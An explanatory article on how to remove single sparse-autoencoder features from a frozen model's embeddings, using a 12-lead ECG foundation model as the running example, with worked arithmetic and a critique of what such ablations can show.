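# Removing single sparse features from a frozen model to test what its outputs depend on

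## Sparse features of a frozen model, and the inference that ablation tests

Feature ablation tests what a trained neural network's output depends on. The experimenter splits the network's internal representation of an input into components, sets one to zero, leaves the rest unchanged and measures the output again. If a model's score for a heart disorder drops when the component that tracks the disorder is removed, that is evidence that the score depended on it. The components usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs became popular in research on language models, and researchers have since applied them to models of heart recordings, brain recordings and single cells.

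### A frozen model and its embeddings

A foundation model is a network trained once, usually on a large body of unlabelled data, and then reused by other people for many tasks. Reusing one takes the least computation when its weights are frozen, meaning left unchanged. In *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark of models for electrocardiograms (ECGs), Filice, De Rose and colleagues (2026) follow the usual routine of running recordings through the frozen model, saving the vectors that come out, and training a light classifier such as logistic regression on them.

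The running example is the 12-lead ECG model that Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik (2026) decomposed with an SAE in *CADENCE*. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity from the body surface, and the standard version shows it from twelve viewpoints, called leads. The QRS complex is the sharp spike in each heartbeat, produced as the electrical signal spreads through the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. In left bundle branch block, the pathway to the left ventricle conducts slowly or not at all, so that ventricle activates late and the QRS complex widens. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting in a coordinated way. The beats come at irregular intervals, and an uneven, low-amplitude baseline replaces the small wave that normally precedes each QRS complex.

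The model cuts each lead of a ten-second, twelve-lead recording into 100 pieces of 100 milliseconds. Each piece is a token, so a recording has 1,200 tokens. Each of the model's six layers computes an update for every token, partly from the other tokens, and adds it to that token's running vector, called the residual stream. After each layer, every token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so the embeddings for one recording contain 1,200 × 768 = 921,600 numbers.

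That is too many vectors for a simple classifier, so researchers pool the 1,200 into one. Mean pooling averages each of the 768 coordinates over the tokens, max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate, and last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. If a quantity equals 10 on twelve tokens around a single abnormal beat and zero on the other 1,188, its maximum is 10 and its mean is 0.1. The maximum doesn't show how long the event lasted, and the mean can be the same for a brief strong event as for a long faint one. Duan and colleagues use means for the embedding. For the activations of their SAE features they use maxima, because many ECG abnormalities are brief and an average would dilute them.

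### Why the components are not single neurons

A single neuron, or one of the 768 coordinates, often responds to several unrelated things. This property, called polysemanticity, makes it a poor choice of unit to switch off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

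The geometry of the residual stream also gives a concept no particular reason to line up with a single coordinate. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no operation there singles out individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, and get essentially the same computation. A concept may instead have a direction, a fixed pattern across all 768 numbers. The direction's strength in a given embedding is roughly the dot product of the two. The survey treats this "linear representation hypothesis" as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

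In the ECG model, much of the layer-6 embedding's information about left bundle branch block is spread across coordinates. The usual measure of how well a score detects a disorder is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the best single coordinate reaches 0.891, while a linear classifier that uses all 768 reaches 0.984.

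Superposition is the best-known explanation of why units end up mixed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the dot product with its arrow is 1. If only the second is active, the dot product with the first arrow is −0.5, and setting negative values to zero removes this error. If both are active, the reading for the first falls to 0.5, half its true value. The method works as long as features seldom occur together, so the explanation requires sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input.

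Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and that SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Work from the autumn of 2026 also suggests that polysemanticity is limited. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in one language model have a single main role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons have one dominant causal role, though some are polysemantic.

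*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These findings concern neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives the individual axes a meaning. The ECG features, however, come from the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) doubts that there is superposition in the MLP neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream. If that is right, interpretable MLP neurons would do little to make the 768 coordinates of an ECG embedding interpretable one at a time.

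### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an embedding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on saved embeddings from one layer of the model under study. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, written for medical readers, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) stress that recording the embeddings does not alter the model's computation and that each layer of interest needs its own SAE.

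Let $x$ be a token's embedding with $d$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The encoder turns $x$ into $m$ activations, most of them zero. In the notation of *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), lightly simplified, the steps are

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi), \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}_k(a).$$

The first step gives every feature a raw score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding:

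$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

Here $d_j$, the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is the feature's activation, and $b$ is a bias shared by all inputs. Suppose an SAE has four features with raw scores 3.1, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2, and $k = 2$. The SAE keeps the first and fourth features, and the rebuilt embedding is $b + 3.1\,d_1 + 2.2\,d_4$. When the decoder directions have length one, as in the ECG study, an activation is the length of the vector its feature adds.

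Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Older SAEs used a penalty on the sum of the activations instead of a TopK rule. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty partly because it shrinks all activations towards zero. Neither objective uses diagnoses. People name a feature after training, by looking at which inputs activate it.

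Duan and colleagues trained their SAEs on about nine million tokens from 150,000 ECGs, after standardising each coordinate. Their dictionary has 8,192 features, which they call atoms. They use the variant described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. With $k = 128$, the average token has 128 active features. About a fifth of the features are dead, meaning they hardly ever fire.

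The rebuilding is not perfect. Written out in full,

$$x = b + \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j + e,$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the embedding that no feature accounts for. In the ECG study the SAE explains about 97% of the variance, and the remainder may or may not matter to a given output.

For left bundle branch block, the best single feature reaches an AUROC of 0.979, close to the 0.984 of the classifier that uses every coordinate of the embedding. The best feature would be expected to have some advantage over the best single coordinate, since the dictionary has 8,192 features and the embedding only 768 coordinates. Still, the feature is an attractive candidate for removal because it can be named and separates the cases about as well as the whole embedding.

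### Two kinds of output

An ablation needs an output to measure, and there are two quite different kinds.

One is a readout, a separate predictor that the experimenter trains on the embedding and then freezes. With a linear readout on the mean-pooled embedding $\bar{x}$, the score is

$$s = w \cdot \bar{x} + c, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} .$$

The score $s$ is the logit, and $p$ is the probability computed from it. Experimenters tend to report the logit because the same change in logit changes the probability less near 0 and 1. Lowering the logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, but reduces 0.95 only to about 0.87. AUROC can fail to show an effect because it depends only on how cases rank, so an edit that lowers every patient's logit by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Duan and colleagues measure logits, using readouts trained on the layer-6 embedding without input from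 the SAE.

The other kind of readout is the model's own output. The experimenter puts an edited embedding back in the middle of the network, lets the remaining layers run, and looks at the final prediction. Gao and colleagues removed individual features from language models and measured the effect on the logits for the next token. They also replaced the embedding in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so swapping in a reconstruction can be a sizeable edit even before any feature is removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) reports a slight effect from the same replacement in three models of brain recordings, fine-tuned to tell normal from abnormal, where the AUROC stayed within 0.017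 of the original. Its experiments on individual concepts, however, used frozen linear probes, which are readouts of the first kind.

With a linear readout, the effect of an edit is simple arithmetic. But the model's remaining layers are nonlinear and may amplify the change, damp it or compensate for it. In the ECG model, layer 6 is the last encoder layer, so no later encoder layer can alter the effect of an edit made there.

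### From a falling score to a claim about the model

Suppose a feature fires on recordings with left bundle branch block and seldom on others. This shows only a correlation. Probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can decode a concept from the embedding, gives the same kind of evidence. The feature might track QRS width or the patient's age, and the output might not depend on it at all. Ablation compares the model's output on the same recording, under the same weights, with and without the feature. If the logit for left bundle branch block falls, the natural conclusion is that the output depends on the concept, but this inference requires four premises.

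1. The feature is a real unit of the model.
2. The edit removes that feature and nothing else.
3. The output that moves is one whose basis the experimenter wants to know.
4. The change is specific to the concept.

Therefore, the output depends on the concept.

Each premise can fail. A feature may be a product of the SAE rather than a unit of the model, and accurate reconstruction does little to rule this out. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure worth studying. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

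The edit may also remove more than the target feature. Decoder directions are generally not orthogonal, so subtracting one feature's contribution can change what a readout picks up along other features' directions. Replacing the original embedding with the reconstructed one also discards the reconstruction error.

When an experimenter trains a new readout on a frozen embedding, the readout's logit may depend on a feature that the model's own predictions never use. Measuring how ablation changes that logit therefore may not show what a deployed classifier depends on, which is what its auditor needs to know.

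Specificity can fail in two ways. Removing a feature for wide QRS complexes would lower the score for left bundle branch block, even though the feature does not represent the block itself. Or the edit may degrade the embedding so broadly that it worsens every score, including the one under study. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call such edits "wrecking-ball" interventions.

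## How a single feature is removed

Experimenters can credit a drop in a logit to one feature only if their edit leaves everything else alone. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the input through the frozen model and save each token's embedding $x$ at the chosen layer.
2. Encode $x$ with the SAE to get the activations $z$, decode them to get $\hat{x}$, and save the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
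3. Set the target activation $z_j$ to zero at the chosen tokens and keep all the others as they were.
4. Decode the edited activations.
5. Add the saved error back.
6. Put the result where the original embedding was, and run the remaining layers or apply the readout.
7. Subtract the unedited output from the edited one.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses nearly this recipe. The decoder only adds vectors together, so steps 2 to 5 collapse into a single subtraction:

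$$x' = b + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i\, d_i + e = x - z_j\, d_j .$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) defines ablation directly in this form, with a sum over features when several are removed at once. The encoder is still needed to compute $z_j$.

It is easy to subtract a feature in the wrong units when the SAE was trained on rescaled activations. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on image-model tokens after subtracting a mean and dividing by a scale $\alpha$, so a feature's contribution in the model's own units is $\alpha z_j d_j$. Duan and colleagues standardise each of the 768 ECG coordinates by its own scale, so the vector to subtract is $z_j d_j$ with each coordinate multiplied by its scale. This vector generally points in a slightly different direction from $d_j$.

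The subtraction always moves the embedding along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different outputs on different inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features across many prompts in the language model Gemma-2-2B and found that few changed the output logits in one consistent direction. The effect of an edit in the middle of a network can therefore vary a good deal between inputs, and an average doesn't show that variation.

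### A worked example

Take an embedding with two coordinates, and an SAE with two features and no bias. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activations are 2 and 1. The SAE rebuilds the embedding as

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).$$

The true embedding is $(2.7, 0.7)$, so the error is $(0.1, -0.1)$. The readout has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so its score is the first coordinate, 2.7.

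Removing the second feature gives $(2.7, 0.7) - (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, -0.1)$, and the score falls from 2.7 to 2.1. If the experimenter forgets to add the error back, the edited embedding is $(2.0, 0)$ and the score is 2.0. The score has then fallen by 0.7, but only 0.6 of that comes from removing the feature, and the other 0.1 comes from leaving out the SAE's error.

The readout's weights point exactly along the first feature's direction, and yet removing the second feature lowered the score. The cause is the overlap between the two directions, whose dot product is 0.6. For any linear readout on a single embedding, the change in score is

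$$\Delta s = -\,z_j\,(w \cdot d_j).$$

With a mean-pooled embedding, $z_j$ is the feature's average activation over all tokens, including those where the feature is inactive. Removing a feature can change the score for a disorder just because the feature's direction overlaps with the readout's weights $w$, whatever it represents. Even if a feature tracks the disorder perfectly, removing it doesn't change the score if its direction is at right angles to $w$.

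### Keeping the SAE's error out of the result

Researchers can also keep the SAE's inaccuracy from affecting the measurement by leaving the error out of both runs instead of adding it back. Hoang and colleagues compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so the two runs differ only in the target feature. In the example, the score again falls by 0.6, from 2.6 to 2.0.

The two methods always agree when the readout is linear, but they can disagree when a nonlinear layer follows. Suppose a later unit outputs only the amount by which the score exceeds 2.5. Ablating the feature from the true embedding lowers this unit's output from 0.2 to 0. Ablating it from the reconstruction lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, so the measured effect is half as large. Adding the error back is better here because it measures the effect from the state the model was actually in.

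However, adding the error back can restore part of the removed feature, because the error may contain some of it. For example, if a feature's true strength is 1.2 and the SAE gives it an activation of 1.0, $0.2\,d_j$ remains after the removal. This matters most for SAEs trained with a penalty on activations, because the penalty shrinks them. In the worked example, the SAE instead overestimates the second feature's contribution to the second coordinate, giving 0.8 when the true value is 0.7, so the subtraction leaves −0.1.

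The error can matter even when an SAE explains a high share of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a few extremely large activations cause one direction to dominate the embeddings. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Duan and colleagues measured their 97% in standardised coordinates, so no single coordinate can inflate it in this way, but a direction shared by many coordinates still could.

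### Zero, the mean or another value

Zero is the usual replacement for $z_j$, but any reference value $r$ works. The edit then adds $(r - z_j)\,d_j$ to the embedding. With $r = 0.4$ in the worked example, the score falls by 0.36 instead of 0.6.

The choice of replacement value is older than SAEs. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared replacement values while ablating parts of image networks, and researchers later did the same for whole components of language models. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* credits Marks and colleagues (2024) with the version of ablation for SAE features that stores the SAE's reconstruction error and adds it back.

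The older comparisons disagree on which replacement value does less damage. In the image networks of 2018, replacing with zero did significantly less damage than replacing with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found the opposite for attention heads and MLP blocks, where zero was so disruptive that a working submodel had to keep more components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the general objection that zero is an arbitrary value for such a component. Replacing the component's output with its mean keeps whatever is constant across inputs and removes only what varies.

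The objection that zero is an unusual value is weaker for a sparse feature, which is zero on most tokens. Replacing its activation with the mean is the stranger edit. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 0.05. Setting it to zero changes only the 1% of tokens where it fires. Setting it to the mean subtracts 4.95 at those tokens and adds 0.05 at all the others, where the feature was absent.

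With mean pooling, replacing a feature with its mean also measures something different from replacing it with zero. In a recording with exactly the average amount of the feature, the additions and subtractions from mean replacement cancel, so a linear readout doesn't change. Zero replacement removes the feature's whole contribution. Mean replacement is therefore better for measuring the effect of a recording's *excess* of a feature, and for the occasional feature that is active nearly everywhere. For a feature that marks a rare abnormality, zero replacement comes closer to showing what the output would be without it.

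Resample ablation takes the replacement value from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that resample ablation averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of one average replacement. For the feature above, 99% of the sampled values would be zero, so resampling would be nearly the same as zero ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, which is to replace the value with a constant chosen by optimisation.

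### One token or all of them

Zeroing a feature at every token changes only the tokens where the feature is active. For example, if an ECG feature is active only on one premature beat, zeroing it leaves the recording's other tokens unchanged.

Removing a feature at a single token can miss most of its effect. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested eight hand-picked features in an image classifier that represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid. Zeroing a feature at its strongest location lowered the correct aircraft's logit by 0.007 on average, while zeroing it at all 49 locations lowered the logit by 0.098, about fourteen times as much. The classifier averages the grid right after the edited layer, so each location contributes only 1/49 of the pooled embedding. Each token contributes even less in the ECG model, where a mean-pooled readout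 gives it a weight of 1/1,200.

When the edit comes earlier in a network, another reason to edit every token is that later attention layers can copy the removed information from unedited tokens.

A further problem with language models is that many experiments look only at the last token before the prediction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined features that a statistical test had linked to particular tasks in GPT-2 and two Gemma models. For about a third of these feature–task pairs, ablation had an appreciable estimated effect that a probe on the final token missed. Almost none of the features with missed effects ever fire at that token, so ablating them there would have changed nothing.

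Guo and colleagues edit every position except the first. The first token often carries the extreme activations that Delisle and Tan describe. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out that position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

### Removing part of a feature

A graded ablation subtracts a fraction $t$ of the contribution:

$$x'(t) = x - t\,z_j\,d_j, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

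*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) uses this convention, in which $t = 1$ is full removal. Duan and colleagues use the reverse scale, in which a dose of 1 leaves the feature intact and a dose of 0 removes it.

With a linear readout, removing half of a feature moves the score exactly half as far as removing all of it, so intermediate doses add no information. Duan and colleagues report that the logit for each target falls monotonically as they lower the dose. For their linear readouts, this must happen whenever full removal lowers the logit, so it is not additional evidence.

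The curve can be informative when it is measured after a nonlinear computation. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* gradually removed one feature from a model of three-dimensional shapes, decoding the result along the way. Pieces of the object disappeared from one place and appeared in another instead of sliding to their new positions. Removing the feature all at once would have shown the moved pieces, but not that the change was abrupt.

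Removing only a small part of a feature also keeps the embedding closer to its natural state, and gradient estimates of an ablation's effect are most accurate for small removals. But if later layers respond abruptly, the effect of removing a tenth of a feature is weak evidence of the effect of removing all of it.

### Embeddings that no real input produces

Features tend to occur in combinations, and removing one can leave a combination that never occurs naturally. For instance, left bundle branch block widens the QRS complex. If an SAE had one feature for the block and another for the width, zeroing only the width feature would produce the embedding of a block with no widening. The model would never have processed such an embedding in training, so its output might not reflect how it handles real recordings.

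*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem geometrically. Suppose all natural embeddings of some class lie in a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc, even though each coordinate is ordinary by itself.

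They also tested three common kinds of intervention in real models and measured a shift with each one. Their SAE measurement covered whole reconstructions, not the removal of single features, so it is more an argument for adding the error back than an estimate of the effect of subtracting one feature.

Removing a single feature can give an embedding a component it didn't have before, because features can partly cancel each other. Suppose the model's embedding is $(10, 0)$, and the SAE builds it from two features with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with an activation of 6.25. Their first coordinates add up to 10, and their second coordinates, 3.75 and −3.75, cancel. Removing the first feature leaves $(5, -3.75)$, so the second coordinate is no longer zero. Its new value comes entirely from how the SAE split up the embedding.

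Delisle and Tan found signs of this in language models. Their SAEs rebuild the dominant direction from several features that are only partly aligned with it, and the features' other components can cancel one another. For each of the 50 most important features, they removed only the part of its contribution at right angles to the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A large ablation effect in these models may therefore come mainly from uncancelled components that the model would not have produced, and adding the error back does not prevent this.

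Grant and colleagues call a shift to an unnatural embedding harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. For example, movement at right angles to a linear readout's weights doesn't change the readout's output. They call a shift pernicious if it activates pathways that were inactive on natural inputs. Such a pathway can produce the output that the experimenter predicted, but for the wrong reason, or change the model's behaviour in untested situations. They built synthetic networks that show both outcomes, but how often ablations cause them in trained models is an open question.

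The ECG experiment applies a linear readout directly to the edited embedding, so the edit cannot activate hidden pathways. Removing a feature could still change the score if that feature had been cancelling out another feature's contribution.

### When the measured output is another sparse code

Some experiments remove a feature at one layer and then check which SAE features change at the next. If the next layer's SAE uses a TopK rule, the count of changed features can be misleading, because a small change in one score can cause large changes in two activations. Suppose the SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 3.1, 2.2 and 2.15. If the ablation lowers the second score to 2.1, the second feature's activation falls from 2.2 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.15.

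Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often altering one feature changes which features the next layer's SAE keeps. The study used five public pairs of SAEs for small language models. These SAEs keep 16 or 32 of their 32,768 features at each token. Zeroing one feature changed the set kept at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and scaling it to 0.9 of its activation changed the set in 19–25%. When zeroing changed the set, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in the next layer's feature activations.

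In two ReLU SAEs, which have no quota, an ablation still moved at least one feature across zero in 69% of cases. Those features accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU activation grows smoothly from zero. The ECG SAE falls somewhere between SAEs with a quota and ReLU SAEs, because its features have a fixed threshold and do not compete for places, but an activation still jumps when its score crosses the threshold.

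Much of the turnover under TopK does not reflect an equally large change in the model. Li decoded the changes from entering and leaving features into the embedding space. At the median, the decoded change was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the embedding, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. On a test of subject–verb agreement, the features that entered the selection accounted for only 8% of the ablation's effect on the output. Measuring the model's outputs, or at least the next SAE's scores before selection, is therefore a more reliable way to find out what an ablation did to the model than listing the features that switched on or off.

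### How ablation differs from other interventions

Several other methods change a representation and measure the output. The table shows them applied to the worked example, where the original score is 2.7.

| Intervention | What changes | Edited embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | Subtract the second feature's contribution | (2.1, −0.1) | 2.1 |
| Steering | Add the second direction with a chosen strength of 2 | (3.9, 2.3) | 3.9 |
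| Activation patching | Give the second feature its activation from another input, here 0.5 | (2.4, 0.3) | 2.4 |
| Neuron ablation | Set the first coordinate to zero | (0, 0.7) | 0 |
| Concept erasure | Remove everything along the second direction | (1.39, −1.04) | 1.39 |
| Masking the input | Hide part of the input and run the model again | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Steering tests what happens when a direction is stronger than usual, including on inputs where the feature was inactive. The experimenter has to choose the strength, and some choices are extreme. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature by as much as 15. Ablation removes whatever amount of the feature is present, and Li chose it for the study of image models because it "has no strength to tune".

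Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different input, so it can test whether a feature carries the difference between the two inputs. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* uses it in a model of electronic health records. Patching a source feature measurably changed target features downstream, which supports the idea that the model builds features for clinical syndromes from simpler ones.

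Neuron ablation removes one coordinate, including every feature's contribution to it. In the example, this removes the first feature, the second feature's entire contribution to the readout, and part of the error.

Concept erasure and feature ablation can involve the same direction, but erasure removes the embedding's entire component along that direction, whichever features put it there. The dot product of $(2.7, 0.7)$ with $d_2$ is 2.18, so erasure subtracts $2.18\,d_2$, whereas ablation subtracts $1\,d_2$. Most of the difference comes from the first feature, which overlaps with the second. Erasure is better for testing whether the model can produce an output without any linearly available information about a concept, while ablation tests what one dictionary entry contributes.

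Masking hides part of the input, so it removes every feature that region would have produced. Sharma compared masking with feature removal on the same aircraft features. Blurring the image patch where a feature was strongest lowered the correct class's logit by 0.478, compared with 0.080 for a random patch. Blurring a 3 × 3 neighbourhood lowered it by 4.503, compared with 1.074 for a random neighbourhood, and changed the predicted aircraft in 22% of cases. Removing the feature itself at all locations lowered the logit by 0.098 and never changed the prediction. The blurring results show that the classifier depends on those parts of the picture, but not that it depends on the feature, because landing gear, for example, may activate several other features that the ablation left in place.

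## Removing single features from an ECG model

In *CADENCE*, Duan and colleagues removed one feature at a time to test four predictions: left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, the patient's age and death within a year. Each logit fell when they removed the feature they had picked for it, and did not change when they removed either of two control features. They conclude that their features behave as "functional units of the model's representation". However, their readouts are linear, so simple arithmetic determines most of this pattern in advance, and the informative part of the result is the size of the drops.

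### The encoder and its dictionary

The frozen model is the smallest version of CSFM, the cardiac sensing foundation model that Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Cardiac health assessment across scenarios and devices using a multimodal foundation model*. They hid 75% of the signal tokens in each recording and 50% of the words in any accompanying report, and trained the model to fill them in. The largest sources of training data were a Brazilian collection of about 1.56 million ECGs and MIMIC-IV-ECG, a Boston hospital database whose ECGs came with the short reports that ECG machines generate automatically.

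Duan and colleagues also trained their SAE on MIMIC-IV-ECG. They divided the patients into a training pool and an evaluation pool, then sampled 150,000 ECGs from the training pool, with extra examples of rare disorders and at most two ECGs per patient. They took sixty tokens from each ECG, which gave the nine million training tokens. The later analyses used about 15,000 ECGs from the evaluation pool.

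CSFM was probably trained on most of the evaluation patients, although the SAE was not. Gu and colleagues used 787,677 of the database's roughly 800,000 recordings and put 80% of their data into training. The labels also overlap with the pretraining data, because Duan and colleagues identify diagnoses by searching for keywords in the machine reports used to pretrain CSFM. CSFM may therefore have a feature for left bundle branch block partly because it learned to predict the wording of those reports. This doesn't invalidate an ablation, but it makes the dictionary weak evidence about what a model can learn from waveforms alone.

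Duan and colleagues compared 16 settings before choosing a dictionary of 8,192 features, which explains 0.968 of the variance. In a dictionary four times as large, 70% of the features were dead and explained variance barely rose. Training on ten times as many tokens raised it only to 0.970. The chosen setting also produced the most features specific to a single diagnosis (459), so diagnoses helped decide which SAE to keep, although it was trained without them.

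Many of the features respond to a recognisable part of the trace. An atrial fibrillation feature is active on the quivering baseline between QRS complexes. Another feature is active on a single early, wide beat and the pause after it. A third is active on the sharp spike that a pacemaker produces just before each QRS complex.

The best feature for each condition separates cases much better for some conditions than for others. The AUROC is 0.984 for sinus bradycardia (a slow but otherwise regular rhythm), but only 0.712 for low QRS voltage and 0.684 for left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickening of the main pumping chamber). Clinicians judge the last two largely by the absolute height of the waves. The preprocessing likely contributes to the poor results because it rescales every lead to the same spread, which removes that information. All of these figures are slightly inflated because Duan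 and colleagues picked the best feature for each condition on the same test set they used to score it.

### Four targets and two controls

For each target, Duan and colleagues trained a linear readout on the mean-pooled layer-6 embeddings of recordings and froze the readout. They then used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find the feature that contributes most to the readout's logit. On 80 "high-confidence" ECGs that have the target, they multiplied that feature's activation by doses from 1 down to 0, decoded the edited activations and applied the readout again.

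They repeated the procedure with two other features. One was a random feature with a similar activation frequency and strength. The other strongly tracks atrial fibrillation, and they chose it because its direction is at right angles to the target's readout weights. Neither changed the target's logit. The table gives the results for the target features at dose 0 and the factor by which each change multiplies the odds.

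| Target | Definition | Change in logit | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | Keyword in the machine's report | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| Wide QRS complex | Machine-measured width of 120 ms or more | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| Age | Hospital record, with no stated cut-off | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| One-year mortality | Hospital record | −0.27 | 0.76 |

The readout for left bundle branch block learns to reproduce the machine's diagnosis, including any mistakes. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025), which compressed heartbeats into 30 variables, took a stricter approach, using code that applies published clinical criteria for the block to each ECG.

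A wide QRS complex is a measurement with several possible causes, including left or right bundle branch block and a pacemaker that stimulates the ventricles directly. The readouts for left bundle branch block and wide QRS could therefore depend on the same feature or on two very similar ones. Duan and colleagues compared the average feature activations of different concepts and found cosine similarities of 0.80–0.87 in a group that includes both of these targets, although the similarity between left and right bundle branch block was only 0.35. They report how each removal affected its own target, but not the other three, so the results do not show whether removing the feature for left bundle branch block also lowers the wide-QRS score.

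Gu and colleagues predicted age as a number of years. Duan and colleagues' readout has a logit and "positive" cases, so it needs two classes, presumably older and younger patients. They do not state the age cutoff or which class is positive, so the −0.36 is hard to interpret. Distinguishing patients over 80 from the rest could draw on different features than distinguishing those over 50.

No particular wave shape defines one-year mortality (whether the patient died within a year), but an ECG does carry information about it. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest CSFM on Brazilian recordings to predict it and reached an AUROC of 0.835. A mortality readout probably combines signs of many conditions, so a single feature might account for less of its score.

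### What the linear readout decides in advance

The earlier formula for a linear readout applies to the ECG experiment if we account for the averaging over tokens and reverse the SAE's rescaling.

Let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, $\mu$ the mean that the experimenters subtract, and $D$ a diagonal matrix that holds the scale of each coordinate. The SAE receives $D^{-1}(x_t - \mu)$. Undoing the rescaling gives

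$$x_t = \mu + D\Big(b + \sum_i z_{ti}\, d_i + e_t\Big),$$

where $z_{ti}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ and $e_t$ is the reconstruction error. Removing feature $j$ everywhere subtracts $z_{tj}\,D d_j$ from each token. If $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activation over all 1,200 tokens, the pooled embedding changes by $-\bar z_j\,D d_j$. The readout's score is $s = w \cdot \bar x + c$, so

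$$\Delta s_j = -\,\bar z_j\; (w \cdot D d_j).$$

At dose $\delta$ the change is $(1-\delta)\,\Delta s_j$, which is a straight line.

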